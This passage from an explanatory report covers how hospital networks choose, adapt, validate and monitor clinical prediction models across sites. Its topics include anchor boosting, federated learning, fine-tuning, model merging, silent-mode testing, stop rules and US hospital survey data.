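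| Model | Sum of squared errors | Average error in the first database | Average error in the second | Loss with γ = 1 | Loss with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 100 | 154 |
| Q | 110 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Ordinary regression selects P. With γ = 4, P's penalty is 3 × (100 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.09) = 54, so the method selects Q.

P's smaller errors might come from a variable such as the use of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians give these drugs to very ill patients, so their use predicts death. The strength of that link depends on how readily each hospital prescribes them, even though their effect on blood pressure should be the same everywhere. A model that relies on the link will tend to overestimate the risk of death at some hospitals and underestimate it at others.

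For linear models, the method provably minimises the worst error over new hospitals that differ in the same ways as the training hospitals, but by a larger amount, which γ sets. Londschien and colleagues extended the method to boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *anchor boosting*, the target for each new tree is a patient's own error plus (γ − 1) times the average error in that patient's database. For example, if γ is 4, the patient's error is 0.1 and the database's average error is 0.2, the target is 0.7. The guarantee for linear models doesn't carry over to boosted trees.

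The researchers trained on six of the databases, leaving each out in turn for testing. They used three unusual ones only for testing: a children's unit in China, a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. In predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, anchor boosting lowered the average squared error by about 1% at four of the nine databases and about 3% at the children's unit.

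A 1% improvement sounds negligible, so they also estimated how many local patients a purely local model would need to match each score. At some databases, it needed about twice as many patients to match the best anchor model as to match the same model without the penalty. This scale makes small gains look large, because a model's error falls slowly once it has been trained on a few thousand patients.

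The size of the gain also depends on choosing γ well. The usual method is to leave out each training hospital in turn and keep the value that works best on average. This typically selected a γ between 1 and 4, which suited the six similar databases but was too small for the unusual ones. A network therefore can't expect the largest gains in the study, since it won't know the best γ for a hospital it hasn't seen.

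These gains are all at databases the model had not seen. The penalty cannot improve accuracy on the training data, because ordinary regression already gives the lowest possible squared error there. In the invented example, moving from P to Q raises the sum of squared errors from 100 to 110. Before choosing γ, a network should check how much each value reduces accuracy on held-back patients from the training databases.

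### Using the outside model, refitting it or starting again

How much local data a hospital has also affects which model will work best there. Londschien and colleagues drew random groups of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from each database, 20 times for each size. For each group, they compared a model trained elsewhere, the same model refitted to the local patients and a model trained on the local patients alone. They found three regimes:

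- With very few local patients, the hospital should use the outside model as it is. It shouldn't even use its own patients to choose the settings.
- With more patients, it should refit the outside model.
- With many patients, it should ignore the outside data and train its own model.

Refitting a linear model means minimising the squared errors on local patients plus α times the squared distance between the new weights and the outside model's weights. The larger α is, the closer the refitted model stays to the original and the less it adapts to local data. For boosted trees, the researchers kept each tree's splits, such as "is lactate above 2?", and changed only the values the tree adds to the prediction. For example, if a tree added 0.5, the value fitted to local data is 0.1, and the old value gets 80% of the weight, the new value is 0.42.

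For five of the six similar databases, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had data from about 10,000 to 50,000 of its own patients. At the children's unit, the outside data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine. Some of the largest figures are projections from curves that the researchers extended beyond the number of patients in a database.

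These thresholds are for four intensive-care tasks, so a network planning a sepsis alert for emergency departments should draw its own curves. The curves also show only which model the new hospital should run, not whether the refitted version should replace the model at the home hospitals.

### Training together without sharing records

*Federated learning* lets hospitals train one model together without pooling their records. In the simplest version, federated averaging, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back for another round of training.

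Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, tested a system of this kind on 101,766 hospital stays of patients with diabetes, predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days. The table gives AUROCs from the paper's supplement. The *pooled* model was trained on all the participating clinics' records in one place.

| Participating clinics | At those clinics, each training alone | At those clinics, federated | At unseen clinics, federated | At unseen clinics, pooled |
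|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.629 | 0.538 | 0.659 |
| 10 | 0.575 | 0.623 | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| 25 | 0.542 | 0.615 | 0.549 | 0.651 |
| 50 | 0.542 | 0.635 | 0.554 | 0.654 |

With 50 clinics, a member gains 0.093 by joining, so joining seems sensible, while a hospital outside the group that could use either finished model would do 0.10 better with the pooled one.

The size of that second gap is uncertain. The main text of the same paper reports 0.597 for the federated model and 0.613 for the pooled one at unseen clinics, also with 50 clinics taking part. With ten clinics, it reports the federated model ahead. The clinics are also artificial, made by cutting one public dataset into 130 equal slices. Real hospitals would differ more from each other.

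Calibration got worse in some of the tests. With three clinics, the Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.159 for the separate models to 0.264 for the federated model. About 11% of patients in the unseen clinics returned within 30 days. If the rate was similar at the three participating clinics, predicting an 11% risk for every patient would have scored about 0.10. The federated model ranked patients better than the separate models but gave less accurate risks.

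Real hospitals have tried federated learning too. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology*, connected six German university hospitals to train a program that outlines diseased areas on lung scans. They measured its accuracy with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the radiologists' outlines to 1 for a perfect match. At the three hospitals where radiologists drew the outlines by hand, they compared what a hospital would get in different situations:

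| The hospital's situation | Average Dice score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| It joins the federation and combines the shared model with its own | 0.47 (0.43–0.52) |
| It stays out and combines the other hospitals' shared model with its own | 0.46 (0.41–0.50) |
| It stays out and has no model of its own | 0.42 (0.37–0.46) |

Combining here means running both models and averaging their outputs. The first two results are nearly the same, so a hospital that can train its own model might gain little from joining if other hospitals will share theirs.

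Adding the other three hospitals didn't improve every measure for either group. At those three, software drew the outlines and staff corrected them, which produced many more small, separate patches. The researchers couldn't inspect the hospitals' data directly and found some inconsistencies only because the model did noticeably worse at certain hospitals.

### When the shared model is worse for a member

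In *IOP-FL*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to adapt a federated model to hospitals inside and outside the federation. Each member hospital keeps a personal version of the model, which learns from that hospital's patients and from the group's combined updates. For an outside hospital, the method mixes the layers of all the personal versions and the shared one into a new model. It chooses the mix using the outside hospital's unlabelled scans, favouring mixes that produce outlines that are smooth, confident and stable when noise is added to a scan.

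The table gives Dice scores, multiplied by 100, for outlining the prostate on MRI scans from six sources. The researchers left each hospital out of the federation in turn to get the scores in the outside columns.

| Hospital | Inside: own data only | Inside: federated averaging | Inside: IOP-FL | Outside: federated averaging | Outside: IOP-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.0 | 92.3 | 93.4 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
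| B | 91.8 | 85.9 | 92.2 | 84.4 | 90.5 |
| C | 90.4 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 88.3 |
| D | 84.9 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| E | 91.4 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 80.1 | 84.3 |
| F | 80.5 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| Average | 87.8 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 89.3 |

Federated averaging raised the members' average score by 1.4 points, but members B, D and E would have done better with their own models. IOP-FL had the highest average in both settings, and none of those three did worse with it than with their own models.

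The individual results come from very few patients. Each source had 12 to 30 scans and kept a fifth of them for the internal test, so an internal score can depend on as few as two or three scans. The external scores use all of a hospital's scans, so the two aren't directly comparable. IOP-FL also adapts to the external hospital's scans, so the hospital counts as an internal site for the version it receives.

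### Tuning a model to one hospital

A hospital can also take a finished model and tune it with its own labelled patients. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a large model on 57,726 intensive-care stays from the Boston database MIMIC-IV. Unchanged, the model had an average AUROC of about 0.65 on three other datasets. After they tuned it with 1% of the labelled data from a Swiss hospital, roughly 300 stays, it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 there, depending on which part of each long record it used.

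Some of the original drop probably came from missing variables, since the Swiss data included only 38 of the 951 kinds of event the model had learned from. In most datasets, tuning the model with 30% of the local data beat training a new one on all of it. The exception was the largest dataset, with 127,549 stays, which fits the finding that outside data stop helping hospitals with many patients of their own.

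Tuning can make a model worse where it used to work, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, and tuning changes those weights to suit the new patients. If the new hospital has no transplant patients, for example, nothing in its data keeps tuning from damaging the predictions for them. The Swiss results therefore don't show whether a hospital network could also use the tuned version in Boston.

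Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported scores in *T³* that look like severe forgetting. They fine-tuned CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, on a collection of retinal photographs. Its accuracy on that collection rose from 43.5% to 58.8%, but on a second collection it fell from 78.3% to 39.1%.

The loss may be smaller than it looks. Before tuning, the model scored exactly 43.5% on the original photographs, on noisy copies and on pixelated copies, which suggests it gave almost every photograph the same answer. If so, its 78.3% on the second collection mainly reflects how common one category is there. Evaluators can catch this by reporting accuracy for each category, or the AUROC, alongside overall accuracy.

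*Generalised source-free domain adaptation* aims to avoid forgetting without using the original data. Refitting with a large α has a similar purpose. With either method, the model still needs a test at the home hospital.

### Merging a general and a specialised model

Another way to limit forgetting is to keep both models and mix them whenever a new case arrives. Imam and colleagues call the general CLIP model a generalist and the tuned one a specialist. Their method, T³, averages the two models' weights:

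merged weights = (1 − λ) × generalist + λ × specialist

It sets λ separately for each image according to how much the two models' predictions differ, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−divergence))

When the models agree completely, the divergence is 0 and λ is 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so λ can't exceed 0.67. A separate adjustment then adds 0.5 to λ if the specialist is extremely confident, or subtracts 0.5 if only the generalist is. In this formula, disagreement moves the mix towards the specialist, whereas the paper's abstract describes the method as relying on the generalist when images are unfamiliar.

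The researchers also tested a faster version that uses one average λ for each batch of 32 images, and the table gives its accuracy. "Home" is the collection the specialist was trained on, and "other" is a different collection of the same kind of image.

| Images | Test collection | Generalist | Specialist | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Home | 16.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| | Other | 13.7% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
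| Breast | Home | 59.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| | Other | 46.2% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| Retina photographs | Home | 43.5% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| | Other | 78.3% | 39.1% | 79.1% |
| Retina cross-sections | Home | 23.9% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| | Other | 30.8% | 29.8% | 29.8% |

The merged model scored almost as well as the specialist on the internal collection. But for three of the four kinds of image, its score on the external collection was also practically the same as the specialist's. Averaged over external collections and damaged images, the merged model scored 58.2% and the specialist scored 55.0%, and about 96% of that 3.2-point gain came from the retina photographs. On noisy copies of those photographs, the merged model scored 40.5%, lower than both of the models it combined.

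Merging models with fixed weights can be much worse. On the blood cells, a simple average of the generalist's and specialist's weights cut accuracy at home from 98.7% to 24.2%. Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026) explain one cause in *The Mean is the Mirage*. When two hospitals tune the same model separately, a layer's weights can end up pointing in different directions. If the two sets of weights are equally large and the angle between them is ϑ, their average is cos(ϑ ÷ 2) times as large as either set. At 90 degrees the average is 29% smaller, and at 120 degrees it is half as large.

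In models trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches, the researchers found the largest differences in the final layer, which turns the network's features into a diagnosis or other label. So they set the mix for that layer separately and give more weight to whichever model is most confident on each batch.

Merging by batch can also make a patient's result depend on which other patients are in the batch, so the same scan could lead to different answers on different days. As with test-time adaptation, an evaluation has to process patients in their original order, but it also has to keep the batch size fixed.

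### Three rules applied to the same results

Suppose a hospital network runs a sepsis alert at two home hospitals and wants to extend it to two outside hospitals that played no part in developing any of the models. It has three candidates to replace the current model, and each alerts on 10 of every 100 patients at every hospital, so all three create the same workload. The table gives invented figures for the share of sepsis patients each model finds, with each hospital's yearly number of sepsis patients in brackets.

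| Model | Home 1 (900) | Home 2 (600) | Outside 1 (400) | Outside 2 (100) | Patients found (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70% | 66% | 54% | 40% | 1,282 |
| X | 78% | 64% | 56% | 38% | 1,348 |
| Y | 66% | 64% | 60% | 56% | 1,274 |
| Z | 70% | 67% | 60% | 46% | 1,318 |

The network could use any of these rules:

- **Highest average, weighted by the number of patients.** This picks X, which finds 67.4% of all sepsis patients.
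- **A floor at the worst hospital.** If the model must find at least half of the sepsis patients at every hospital, only Y qualifies.
- **No loss at home and a gain outside.** Only Z does at least as well as the current model at both home hospitals and better at both outside ones.

Choosing by weighted average finds the most patients, but small hospitals barely affect the choice. X could miss every sepsis patient at Outside 2 and still find 28 more patients a year than the current model. The floor protects small hospitals, but the choice then depends on where the network sets it. With a floor of 45%, Z would also qualify, and it finds 44 more patients a year than Y. Y would find more than Z only if Outside 2 had over 540 sepsis patients a year instead of 100.

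The third rule suits a network replacing an alert that already works, because no hospital gets a worse one. But it can reject a good model over a difference that may be due to chance. At Home 2, X finds 12 fewer of the 600 patients than the current model does. Suppose X alone finds 24 patients and the current model alone finds 36. The loss is then 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5, so X may be no worse.

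The network can deal with this by setting in advance the largest loss it would accept, for example 3 points, and requiring the evidence to rule out anything larger. X still fails, because its loss at Home 2 could be as large as 4.5 points. If Z and the current model disagree about 40 of Home 1's patients and each finds half of them, the margin of error there is about 1.4 points and Z passes.

The network should also choose its rule before anyone sees the table. With three candidates and three reasonable rules, someone who already prefers a model can find a rule that picks it.

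Choosing a model by its results at outside hospitals is a form of tuning, so a fair external test of that model has to use data from another hospital, one whose results were not used to choose it.

### One shared model or several versions

The network doesn't have to run the same model everywhere. If every hospital used whichever model was best there, the network would find 1,400 patients a year.

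| Arrangement | Versions to maintain | Patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Z everywhere | 1 | 1,318 |
| X everywhere | 1 | 1,348 |
| X at Home 1, Z elsewhere | 2 | 1,390 |
| The best model at each hospital | 3 | 1,400 |

Someone has to retrain and test each extra version, and repair it when a laboratory changes its codes or units. When the network updates its models, it also has to check whether the split is still worthwhile. With two versions and four hospitals, that takes eight sets of results instead of four. Different versions may also put their scores on different scales, as may have happened with Epic's tuned sepsis models.

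Federated training needs its own maintenance. At the German hospitals, nightly backups and mismatched graphics drivers caused training runs to fail, and machines at faster hospitals sat idle while they waited for slower hospitals. Bujotzek and colleagues found that long troubleshooting sessions with local IT staff were their least effective solution.

A separate version is easiest to justify at a large hospital, which has enough patients to train it and to show that it is better. Home 1 would find 72 more sepsis patients a year with X than with Z. At Outside 2, Y would find 10 more than Z, but that estimate comes from only 100 patients, and the network would have to maintain a third model to use Y there.

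## Checking each hospital before and after the model goes live

A hospital network that has chosen a model still doesn't know how well it will perform on next month's patients at a particular hospital. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that only tests at that hospital can show this. They propose replacing external validation with *recurring local validation*, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and keeps repeating the test while the model is in use. If they are right, a network could stop asking for results from other hospitals.

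They argue that models are often tested on whatever outside data are available, from patients who seldom match those the model will be used on. Vendors then sell the model to hospitals in many regions, though good results at two or three sites are weak evidence that it will work at the rest. They question how a readmission model could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Outside tests also report statistics such as the AUROC, which don't measure the benefit to patients because that depends on what local staff do with an alert.

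*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument at greater length. It cites a mortality model tested at 179 US facilities, where differences in patient data significantly affected performance, and Epic's move from one sepsis model for all hospitals to versions fitted to each hospital.

### What outside results still add

The dispute is partly about terminology. When a hospital tests a finished model from elsewhere on its own records, the test is both a local and an external validation, because the hospital had no part in developing the model. Both camps recommend this test for a hospital buying a model, but they disagree about whether the buyer should also want results from other hospitals.

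Youssef and colleagues make a strong case that outside results are not sufficient. The spread of results for the first Epic model is enough to show that. In the longer version, they also suggest that external validation may not be necessary, which the evidence doesn't support. Neither version compares hospitals that tested locally with hospitals that relied on outside results.

Some decisions come before any local data exist. A vendor has to decide whether a model is fit to sell, and a hospital has to choose from several products before it installs one. Youssef and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that a pilot phase still makes sense, because nobody has a validated measure of how similar two hospitals' patients are, and hospitals with similar patients can still differ in workflow and equipment. That is a good reason to run a pilot, but a hospital can't pilot every product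 on the market.

Outside results also show how much hospitals vary, which a test at one hospital cannot. Suppose the eight hospitals in the earlier example, whose AUROCs averaged 0.80, had tested the alert that hospital E is considering. E's test has 54 sepsis cases and gives an AUROC of 0.75, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.83. On the logit scale, E's result has a variance of 0.042, and the forecast from the eight hospitals has a variance of 0.077. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives E's result 65% of the weight and a combined estimate of 0.77, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.82. The outside results add as much precision as about 30 more sepsis cases, which would take E nearly seven months to collect. The calculation assumes that E resembles the eight hospitals, so it would mislead if all eight were large academic centres.

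Many hospitals can't run the tests. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, in *The Challenge Dataset*, expect that most institutions lack the resources to assemble a large local test set. They say these hospitals are left to rely on other people's results, skip the test or give up on the model. For them, good outside results are better than none. A 2026 review, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, recommends both testing in settings like the intended one before deployment and having the local capacity to validate the model, review drift and recalibrate.

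### Old records, then a silent run

The local check should begin with recent records because this takes the least work. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on its latest year of patients, using the developer's threshold and only the information that was in the record at the time of each score. It should check timestamps carefully, because if the system files a lactate result under the time a nurse drew the blood, the model will get the result earlier than staff did.

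The test can be small if the hospital chooses its cases well. Sanayei and colleagues tested four programs at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario that handles about 40,000 chest X-rays a year. They used 410 images, 250 chosen at random and 160 from categories likely to cause trouble, such as poor-quality images and urgent findings. One of the programs was a commercial product whose developer reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%. Sensitivity fell short of developer-reported values by 20.7%, and specificity by 10.5%. On critical findings, sensitivity fell short by 43.4%, with an interval from 27.4% to 59.8%. A radiologist who reviewed the errors found a missed pneumomediastinum, which is air trapped in the centre of the chest. Because the set included extra difficult images, the shortfall may be larger than staff would see on an ordinary day.

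If the model passes, the hospital moves to *silent mode*, in which the model scores live patients and the system stores the scores without showing them to clinicians. This tests the live data feed, which past records can't do. A model can perform worse on live data, as the delirium model did at one of the German hospitals. To find faults in the feed, the hospital can export the same patients' records a few weeks later, score them again and compare each new score with the stored one. Large differences point to missing inputs, delays or wrong units.

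Youssef and colleagues recommend the same order and add that a hospital without past records can begin with silent mode. They cite a general model for predicting deterioration that researchers tuned to COVID-19 patients using small amounts of data from the first weeks of the pandemic.

### How many weeks of silence

The time a silent run needs depends on how often the condition occurs:

weeks = events needed ÷ (encounters per week × incidence)

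Hospital D in the invented network has 25,000 encounters a year, and 2.3% of them involve sepsis. That is 11.1 cases a week, so collecting 100 should take about nine weeks. Because cases arrive unevenly, a hospital that wants a 90% chance of reaching 100 should plan for about 13% more time.

| Hospital | Encounters per week | Sepsis rate | Cases per week | Weeks to 100 cases, on average | Weeks for a 90% chance of 100 |
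|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (academic) | 1,154 | 3.9% | 45 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| C (community) | 769 | 2.3% | 18 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| D (community) | 481 | 2.3% | 11 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| E (critical access) | 115 | 0.9% | 1 | 96 | 109 |

These figures are minimums. If a fifth of patients develop sepsis before the model can score them, as at MetroHealth, Hospital D needs 11 weeks. Staff then need time to establish the outcomes, which takes at least another month for a model that predicts death or readmission within 30 days. Hospital A shouldn't stop after two weeks even if it has its 100 cases, because two weeks include only two weekends and one phase of a flu season.

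Hospital E can't wait two years, but it can count alerts without any outcomes. After four weeks it will have about 460 encounters. If the alert fires for 10% of them, the margin of error is under 3 percentage points, which is enough to tell nurses how much work to expect. To estimate accuracy, E has to rely on several years of past records and on results from similar hospitals.

### Setting the threshold and the stop rules

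After the silent run, the hospital sets its own threshold, because a threshold that works at one site can flag far too many patients at another. It should choose the threshold using the earlier patients from the silent run and check it on the later ones. Youssef and colleagues would also tune the model on the silent-run data. The tuned model must then be tested on new patients, which would take about nine more weeks at D. The hospital should still keep the untuned model's result, because only that result can be compared with untuned results elsewhere.

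Before anyone sees the silent results, the hospital should write down what would stop the launch and what it will do if the results are inconclusive. Suppose D wants an alert that catches at least half of all sepsis cases. If the alert catches 38 of 100, the 95% confidence interval is 28% to 48%, and D should stop the launch. If it catches 45, the interval is 35% to 55%, and D can't tell whether the alert meets the target. A lenient hospital would launch anyway because the model hasn't clearly failed, while a strict one would wait until it had clearly passed.

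A stricter test takes longer. Sanayei and colleagues calculated how many positive cases a test needs for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above a stated minimum. With a minimum of 55%, the test needs 165 cases if the alert's true sensitivity is 65%, which would take 15 weeks at D. If the true sensitivity is 60%, the test needs 639 cases, which would take more than a year. A hospital can shorten the wait by setting a lower minimum or by also counting its past records.

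The rules below use invented limits for hospital D, whose alert flags 9 of every 100 patients.

| When | What the hospital finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Stored and recalculated scores differ for more than 1 patient in 100 | Repair the feed and start the run again |
| Silent run | The alert flags more than 12 of every 100 patients | Raise the threshold and check sensitivity again, or stop |
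| Silent run | The whole interval for sensitivity is below 50% | Stop |
| After launch | Scores are missing, frozen or attached to the wrong patient | Switch the alert off the same day |
| After launch | Fewer than 24 or more than 62 alerts in a week | Investigate within days |
| After launch | A scheduled recheck fails the silent-run standard | Return to the last version that passed, or switch off |

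With 481 patients a week and a 9% alert rate, D expects 43 alerts, with a standard deviation of 6.3. The limits of 24 and 62 are three standard deviations either side of that count. Real weeks vary more than this, because infections come in waves, so D should widen the limits if the silent run shows larger swings.

Someone also needs the authority to act on these rules. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, urges buyers of AI devices to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Staff also need a way to screen for sepsis without the alert. If the hospital has dropped its older screening checklist by the time the model fails, switching the model off leaves patients with less protection than they had before the model was introduced.

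### When clinicians act on the alerts

Outcomes are easiest to interpret during the silent run, when the model can't influence care. After launch, a correct alert may prompt a doctor to treat an infection so early that the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, and the record will then show a false alert. Checking flagged patients more closely can instead make the model look better, as may have happened with the delirium model at Mount Sinai Morningside.

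Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If staff did not respond to the flags, 30 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would have a recorded case of the condition.

| Situation | Recorded cases among flagged patients | Recorded cases among the rest | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent share of correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | 30 | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| Staff prevent 10 cases | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
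| Staff find 10 more cases by testing | 40 | 20 | 67% | 40% |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 60% | 30% |

The model is identical in all four rows. It does the most good in the second row, even though it looks worse there than before. In the last row the two effects cancel, so the figures appear unchanged.

This problem especially affects recurring local validation, because every recheck after launch uses patients whose care the model has influenced. Retraining the model on those patients makes it worse. In the second row, the flagged patients have fewer recorded cases because staff treated them, so a retrained model would learn that such patients are at lower risk. It would then flag fewer of them, and those no longer flagged would lose the early treatment.

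Hospitals that don't yet use the alert give a cleaner comparison. In the invented network, the alert starts at A, B and C in year 1 and at D and E in year 2, so the network can run the model silently at D and E during year 1. If the measured sensitivity falls at A, B and C but holds steady at D and E, staff responses to the alert are a likely reason. A fall at all five hospitals suggests a wider change, such as a new pattern of infections. The same schedule lets the network compare sepsis deaths, which matter more than the AUROC, at hospitals with and without the alert.

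After the last hospital has launched, the network has to use indirect methods:

- It can watch quantities that staff responses barely affect, such as missing inputs and the distribution of scores at admission.
- It can have clinicians review a random sample of charts from flagged and unflagged patients under one definition of sepsis, which shows how many cases staff missed among the unflagged.
- It can record what staff did after each alert, and when, so that reviewers can separate a treated patient from a false alarm.

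Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, the approval of treatments before Medicare pays for them, shows the value of recording human reviews. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The public knows that reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's refusals because the government kept records of the reviews.

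### Scheduled rechecks and what should trigger an extra one

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review, found that 16 of 19 frameworks for governing AI in hospitals included monitoring. How often a hospital rechecks its model should depend on its number of cases, because results from too few cases mostly reflect chance. With a recheck every 200 sepsis cases, hospital A would have a new result about once a month, D every four or five months, and E every four years. E should therefore check its data feed and alert counts continuously, and pool its accuracy results with those of similar hospitals. Small hospitals could use a shared monitoring service. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) studied the feasibility of one in a simulation in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

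A small change between rechecks usually means little. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across quarters of that period. With 100 cases in each quarter, the margin of error would be about 0.06 either way, so chance alone could produce that range. A hospital that retrained its model after every such dip would be reacting to random variation.

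Rechecking all hospitals at the same time makes it easier to trace the cause of a real change. If the score drops only at D, the network should look for a change at D. If it drops everywhere, including the hospitals that supplied the training data, the cause is more likely to be a new version of the model or a change in the disease. The internal hospitals need rechecks as much as the others, because their patients also become less similar to those in the development data over time, as happened with the kidney injury models at the Veterans Affairs hospitals.

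Some events should prompt a retest before the next scheduled one. The review *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* lists changes in devices, imaging protocols and patient population among the things to monitor, along with how often staff override the model.

| Event | What may go wrong | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or laboratory analyser | The model relied on features of the old machine | Compare scores from the new machine with earlier ones, then check accuracy on new cases |
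| New record system | Variables arrive late, in other units or not at all | Send the same patients through the old and new feeds and compare the scores |
| New version of the model | Scores shift, and old thresholds no longer fit | Run the old and new versions side by side, with the new one silent |
| New ward, or a merger with another hospital | The model meets kinds of patient it has not seen | Treat the new group as a new site |
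| New treatment or testing policy | The same record now means a different risk | Check calibration on patients from after the change |

A new version of the model makes every hospital's results out of date, whereas a new scanner at hospital D affects only D's. After a model update, the network needs new results from its internal and external sites before using the new version on patients. If the vendor updates the model every few months, a small hospital may not be able to keep up with the testing, so the purchase contract should let it keep the old version until it has finished.

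### Which US hospitals run these checks

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% of them used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Of the hospitals using these models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to MedTech Dive. Hospitals that built their own models, had higher margins or belonged to a health system tested more often, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

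*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) is a federal brief on the following year's survey. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems. Among those, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had checked at least some for bias, and 79% had monitored at least some after launch. Smaller shares did so for all or most of their models.

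| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of multi-hospital systems | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access hospitals | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |

The share that checked all or most models for accuracy had risen from 63% in 2023, and the share that checked them for bias had risen from 44%. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey and found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on most or all of them. Another 32.6% did none of the three checks on most or all of their models, and 28% of those hospitals had already added generative AI to their record systems.

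These answers probably overstate how much local testing hospitals do. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its network had tested the model only at the main campus. The survey also didn't ask how many patients a test included or what it found. Only half of the hospitals responded, and 15% of those using models said they didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy.

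Later figures cover AI use more than testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI in the 2025 survey. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes an August 2026 industry study, which found that 93% of health systems deploy AI but under half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

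### What regulators and accreditors ask for

US rules will soon require less of vendors. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified record systems have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes this "AI model card", which covers how the developer validated the tool, including any external validation. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from the federal health-IT office, drops the requirement on 28 December 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. Nonalgorithmic reports that the office gave three reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.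 But many alerts inside record systems fall outside the FDA's device review, so a hospital that wants internal and external results for those alerts will have to require them in its contract. For products that do count as devices, the FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence and doesn't require each hospital to run its own test. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers can get planned updates approved in advance, including updates that adapt a product to one site. Tracking after sale is still developing, and ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it build a framework.

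The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own, and to monitor the tool once it is in use. The European Union's AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk. The Act requires manufacturers to use data that reflect the setting where the product will operate and to monitor the product after sale, and it requires hospitals to monitor the product's performance and report problems. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing up to another year. The Act doesn't explicitly require hospitals to measure a model's accuracy on their own patients before switching it on.
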